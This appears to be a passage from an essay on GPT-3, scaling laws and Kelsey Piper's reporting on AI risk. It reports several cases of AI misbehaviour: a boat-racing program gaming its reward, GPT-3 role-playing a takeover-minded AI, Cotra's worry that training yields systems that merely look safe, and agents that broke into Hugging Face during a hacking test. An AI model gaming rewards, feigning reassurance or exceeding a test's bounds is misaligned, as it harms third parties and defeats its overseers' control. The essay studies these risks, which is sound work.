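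Daniel Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had predicted these gains in its work on GPT-2 and had now confirmed them. That is a fair answer, because many people had expected some problem to prevent them. One commenter's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

The longest exchange was about several tests on which GPT-3 scored little better than smaller models. nostalgebraist took these flat lines to mean that more size would not close the gap with fine-tuning. A commenter called dxu objected that a flat line can come before a jump, and listed eight kinds of test where scores had stalled and then risen. nostalgebraist thought most of this was noise. That is plausible for some tests, such as CB, which had fewer than 60 questions in the set used for these comparisons, so luck alone could move a score by ten points. It is not plausible for arithmetic, where each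 score rests on 2,000 problems and two-digit addition went from about half correct to all correct between the two largest models. The flat line on WiC, the test about word meanings, was also misleading, since Matt Brockman later closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt.

nostalgebraist still stood by most of the post when reviewing it later, but withdrew the line that this was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable, calling it "just wrong". The review also admits to having missed that OpenAI seriously meant people to use prompts in practice. The commercial interface came as a surprise.

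In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist made a better version of the critique. The post accepted that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but nostalgebraist saw no evidence that any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably smarter. On this view, most of the advance had come with the smallest of the new models, and extra size mainly "de-noised" their existing abilities, making those abilities more reliable and easier to draw out. BERT-Large, for example, is about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, yet after fine-tuning it did about as well on most of the tests where Brown and colleagues compared them. A bigger model may also score higher only because it is better at guessing which task the prompt is for.

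This argument is convincing for tests that involve sorting or comparing sentences, and it is a good reason not to treat every higher score as a new ability. It explains the jump in arithmetic much less well, since the next largest model had the same examples in its prompts. nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". That prediction was wrong, although the biggest gains in reasoning came from a new kind of training as well as from size.

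### Too little text

Other organisations soon followed OpenAI, though Branwen had doubted in 2020 that many would. By 2022 DeepMind had built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Google had built PaLM, with 540 billion. PaLM beat the average human score on a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*.

These models were huge partly because Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mostly on larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd given their own exponents, which show loss falling faster with data than with parameters. Their reason for favoring size was that larger models learn more from each token.

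Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. To test the finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60.

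By the same rule, OpenAI should have spent GPT-3's compute on a model of about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. So GPT-3's famous size, 175 billion parameters, was partly a mistake. The argument from scale still held, but it now depended on having enough text as well as enough money. Training a model with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would require about 10 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times as many as OpenAI had collected for GPT-3.

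### Diminishing returns

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which later passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test.

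Whether this counted as diminishing returns depends on what the phrase means. Forethought applies it to the scaling laws themselves, since each further cut in loss takes vastly more resources than the last. Gwern's *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that the term should mean doing worse than the known laws predict. Gwern's meaning is the useful one for judging whether scaling had broken down. The 2024 reports didn't establish diminishing returns in that sense, because they described disappointing abilities and gave no losses to compare with a forecast. Forethought's meaning matters more to a company deciding whether to pay for the next model.

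By then the labs had another way to improve their models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, a type of model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a maths problem many times, software checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

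In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an unusually clean measurement of what reinforcement learning adds to a finished language model. After further training by reinforcement learning alone, the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The number of parameters stayed the same, so the gain did not come from a bigger model, though the extra training and much longer answers did use more compute.

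### What training cost

OpenAI did not publish how much it spent to train GPT-3. The cloud company Lambda estimated the cost at $4.6 million in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, while Digital Trends put it at around $12 million. Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million, which was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies. In 2023 Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

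Meanwhile, training compute became cheaper. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That was roughly Lambda's estimate for GPT-3, though V3 used about ten times as much compute. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into a reasoning model cost about $300,000 more.

Better methods also reduced the compute needed for a given result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months. It still attributed more of the total improvement to larger training runs than to better methods.

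## What scaling meant for safety in Piper's reporting

The headline, subtitle and first paragraphs of *GPT-3, explained* present GPT-3 as an impressive program with shortcomings, not as a threat. Twenty months earlier, Piper had argued that AI could become a threat, in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), a long Vox explainer built around nine questions. In November 2020 the EA Handbook, a set of introductory readings for effective altruists, listed the explainer under risks from AI.

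The explainer's argument begins with training. Developers train a system on a goal they can measure, which may differ from what they want, and the system may reach that goal in a way nobody expected. In a harmless example from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire, and never finished the race, but it still outscored human players.

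Piper worried about systems that surpass people in many fields, because they would be better at pursuing a wrong goal and harder to stop. She also raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The argument applies even to a machine without malice, as long as its goal is slightly wrong and it has enough ability to pursue that goal past the point where people can step in. In 2018 that level of ability was much harder to believe in, since the most impressive systems mostly did one thing each.

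### What GPT-3 added

OpenAI found out what GPT-3 could do by testing it after training. Nobody had written it a method for adding three-digit numbers or could point to the parameters that did the adding. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* noted that it was unclear what was going on inside the model. Gwern complained that AI researchers had no coherent model of why GPT-3 was possible at all. David Chalmers wrote in *Philosophers On GPT-3* that the program suggested a "potential mindless path" to general intelligence.

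Scaling added a missing premise to Piper's 2018 argument. If developers can make a system more capable just by enlarging it, its abilities can grow faster than anyone's understanding of how it works. Developers can't check a system's goals if they can't tell what those goals are.

GPT-3 was much weaker evidence for the other half of the argument, about wrong goals. It had learned to predict text and kept nothing between prompts, so it was hard to describe it as pursuing goals in the world. That changed later, when companies used reinforcement learning to train language models to complete tasks.

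In the summer of 2020, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI since the early 2000s, counted GPT-3 as a victory in an old dispute with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to advance through many specialised systems, each with a lot of its own content. GPT-3 could write a small working app from a short description, though OpenAI had not trained it specifically for that. This supports Yudkowsky's view on generality. But GPT-3's loss was about what one would expect from the results of smaller models, so it doesn't support his further claim that AI might leap ahead suddenly.

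### Piper's later articles

Piper explicitly connected scale to danger in *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating* (2022). She explained that researchers worked out the rules older AI programs would follow, whereas small changes to neural networks often improve the results for reasons the engineers don't know. She added that interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, gets harder as they grow.

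Piper described telling GPT-3 to answer as an extremely intelligent and thoughtful person and seeing its answers improve at once. She realised then that AI was unlike other new technologies. This sensitivity to prompts matters for safety because someone who tests a model with the wrong prompt will underestimate what it can do.

She also asked GPT-3 to play an AI bent on taking over humanity and to put its "real thoughts" in brackets. When offered a job teaching struggling readers, it accepted politely, then added in brackets that it could collect data on the pupils and learn to control people. Piper said this didn't show that GPT-3 was plotting anything, because she had asked it to play a villain. But the exchange does show that a reassuring answer from a language model is poor evidence of what the model will do, since it can produce the reassurance and the plot in the same reply.

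Piper quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain how a wrong goal could cause a catastrophe. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program irrigates a farm from a river carrying 100 units of water, and its objective is the harvest, which equals the square root of the water used. Going from 81 units to 100 raises the harvest only from 9 to 10, but the program would still drain the river. If the objective also included the square root of the water left in the river, the program would stop at 50. If its pump could move only 5 units, the wrong objective would hardly matter.

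Ajeya Cotra, an analyst whom Piper quoted, argued that the obvious remedy, correcting the program whenever it does something bad, could train a system to look good to researchers, including on safety, while ignoring what they intended. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, saw no reason why an AI would want to take over the world. Russell's argument applies even to an AI without that desire, such as the irrigation program, which has no interest in rivers.

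Two of the article's claims need correcting. Piper wrote that "nearly half of the smartest people working on AI" saw at least a 10 per cent chance of contributing to humanity's annihilation. Her source was a 2022 survey in which 48 per cent of respondents gave at least that chance to an extremely bad outcome. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and the median answer was 5 per cent. She also wrote that developers had mostly made AI systems smarter by making them bigger, and gave InstructGPT as her latest example. But InstructGPT improved through training on human feedback, and people preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full GPT-3. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New AI risk intro from Vox*, called the article one of the best introductions to AI risk but said it also exaggerated when it described professors "tearing their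 hair out" over AI essays, because the page Piper linked to showed only that chatbots could in theory do the homework.

By December 2025 Piper was writing for the magazine The Argument, and she was now arguing against people who disliked AI and assumed it must therefore be useless. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), she reviewed that year's predictions about AI and found that this assumption had led them to predict badly. She thought disliking AI was reasonable, but that whether it is good is a separate question from whether it works. She was still having to defend the explainer's premise that the systems would become highly capable.

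Her September 2026 article, *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, returns to recursive self-improvement, which by then was company policy. OpenAI had announced that it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic had announced that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Piper expects people to end up reading AI systems' reports on research by other AI systems, with the reports arriving faster than anyone can read them. There are too few people to watch that many agents. She dates the plan to "next spring", a year earlier than the OpenAI date she quotes.

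She could also point to incidents. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. The incident resembles the boat race, but it involved another company's computers rather than a lagoon in a game. It is much better evidence for the 2018 argument than anything GPT-3 did.

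Piper's policy views also hardened. In 2022 she thought slowing development of the most powerful systems might help most, but that the big technology companies would hate it, and she wasn't sure which milder rules would be best. The subtitle of her 2026 piece includes the line "we should regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god".

### Bias, misuse and "stochastic parrots"

Many of GPT-3's critics worried about harms that the model could already cause. Brown and colleagues had measured some of them in the GPT-3 paper. They gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations, and for 83 per cent of them a male word was more likely to come next. They also generated 800 continuations for each of several prompts about people of different races, and scored the words as positive or negative. The words generated about Black people scored lowest in five of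 the seven models they compared. "Terrorism" and "violent" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions.

The gaps between races were only marginally smaller in the larger models. The Wire judged that cleaning the training data well enough to make a fully fair model would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. A September 2020 briefing, *GPT-3 AI language tool calls for cautious optimism*, predicted that stereotypes would matter more as businesses and governments adopted such models.

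The GPT-3 paper expressed less alarm about deliberate misuse. It listed spam, phishing, misinformation and fraudulent essays as possibilities, but the researchers monitored forums where people discussed such schemes and found few experiments with GPT-2 and no successful ones. Professional threat analysts told them that language models were not yet worth the trouble. The researchers expected that to change once models became more reliable and easier to steer. Their view of misuse was thus consistent with Piper's argument that danger grows with ability.

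The best-known critique of large language models came the following March, when Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether these models could be too big. Gebru had by then left Google in a dispute over the paper. She said Google fired her, and Google said she resigned. One of their main arguments is that a huge dataset is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, and a survey had found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. GPT-3's training text included an enlarged version of the same collection. Filtering can make the data less diverse, because deleting every page that contains certain sexual words also deletes pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves.

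Another objection concerned carbon emissions. The paper cites an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for developing one language model, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Patterson and colleagues (2021), most of them at Google, calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that this estimate was 88 times too high. They also estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, so the objection still applies, at least to the largest models.

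The title comes from the paper's description of a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language it has seen, using statistics about how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust fluent text when they shouldn't. Piper calls the phrase "poetic, but ultimately misleading", taking it to mean that AI can only repeat its inputs. This simplifies the paper's description, since stitching pieces together can produce new sentences. But even the original description is hard to reconcile with GPT-3's arithmetic, and much harder to reconcile with what later models can do.

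The paper's practical warnings don't depend on whether language models understand text. The GPT-3 article that fooled nearly everyone in the news experiment got the history of the Methodist church wrong, which would mislead readers either way. A model that fully understood its training text could still pick up the prejudices in it.

Bender has since gone further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that lumping protein prediction, chess and text generation together is marketing. Piper's 2022 article is open to this objection, because it begins by presenting translation, essay writing, art and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as signs of a single advance. AlphaFold's success shows little about what a language model will do. But the objection is weak against GPT-3, which used a single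 set of parameters to translate, add, answer trivia questions and write code.

Despite their tone, both camps think companies are building systems they don't understand well enough, for commercial reasons and with too little outside control. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), Bender and Muldowney say they are criticizing the systems, the companies and the governments in thrall to them, not the people who use AI. In 2022 Piper complained that people who thought AI would never be powerful often ended up siding with technology companies against safety rules. The journalist Brian Merchant now sees a chance of the opposite alliance. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity but thinks that idea may help the movement against big tech.

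### Bottlenecks and resilience

A third position accepts much of what Piper says about AI's abilities but disputes what follows from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than with a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the slow pace of change in people and organisations will limit how fast it has effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the three researchers would ask how to make the trials faster.

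Kapoor and colleagues think some of the industry's strongest critics, like many of its chief executives, wrongly assume that a superintelligent AI would remove such obstacles. These critics put most of their effort into slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever anyone does, so they want a range of defences. Alignment, which is making a system's goals match what people want, is only one of these. The most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm.

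The clearest factual disagreement with Piper is about recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues take it seriously enough to plan regular tests. They argue that AI does far better on tasks whose answers software can check than on open-ended ones, and in their first test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. If research is mostly open-ended, the companies' timetable is too fast. But the labs have released stronger models since that test, and much of AI research consists of running experiments and scoring the results, which is the kind of work AI does best.

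Slow institutions also protect better against some dangers than others. A hospital has to adopt an AI system before the system can change how it treats patients, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company having to adopt anything. Stronger security, which is a form of resilience, would still help against an attack by a criminal, a government or a badly trained agent. Piper could consistently support it along with regulation of the labs. The disagreement is over how much to rely on it. If AI systems soon do most of the work of designing their successors, as she fears, defenders may have very little time to prepare for each new model.
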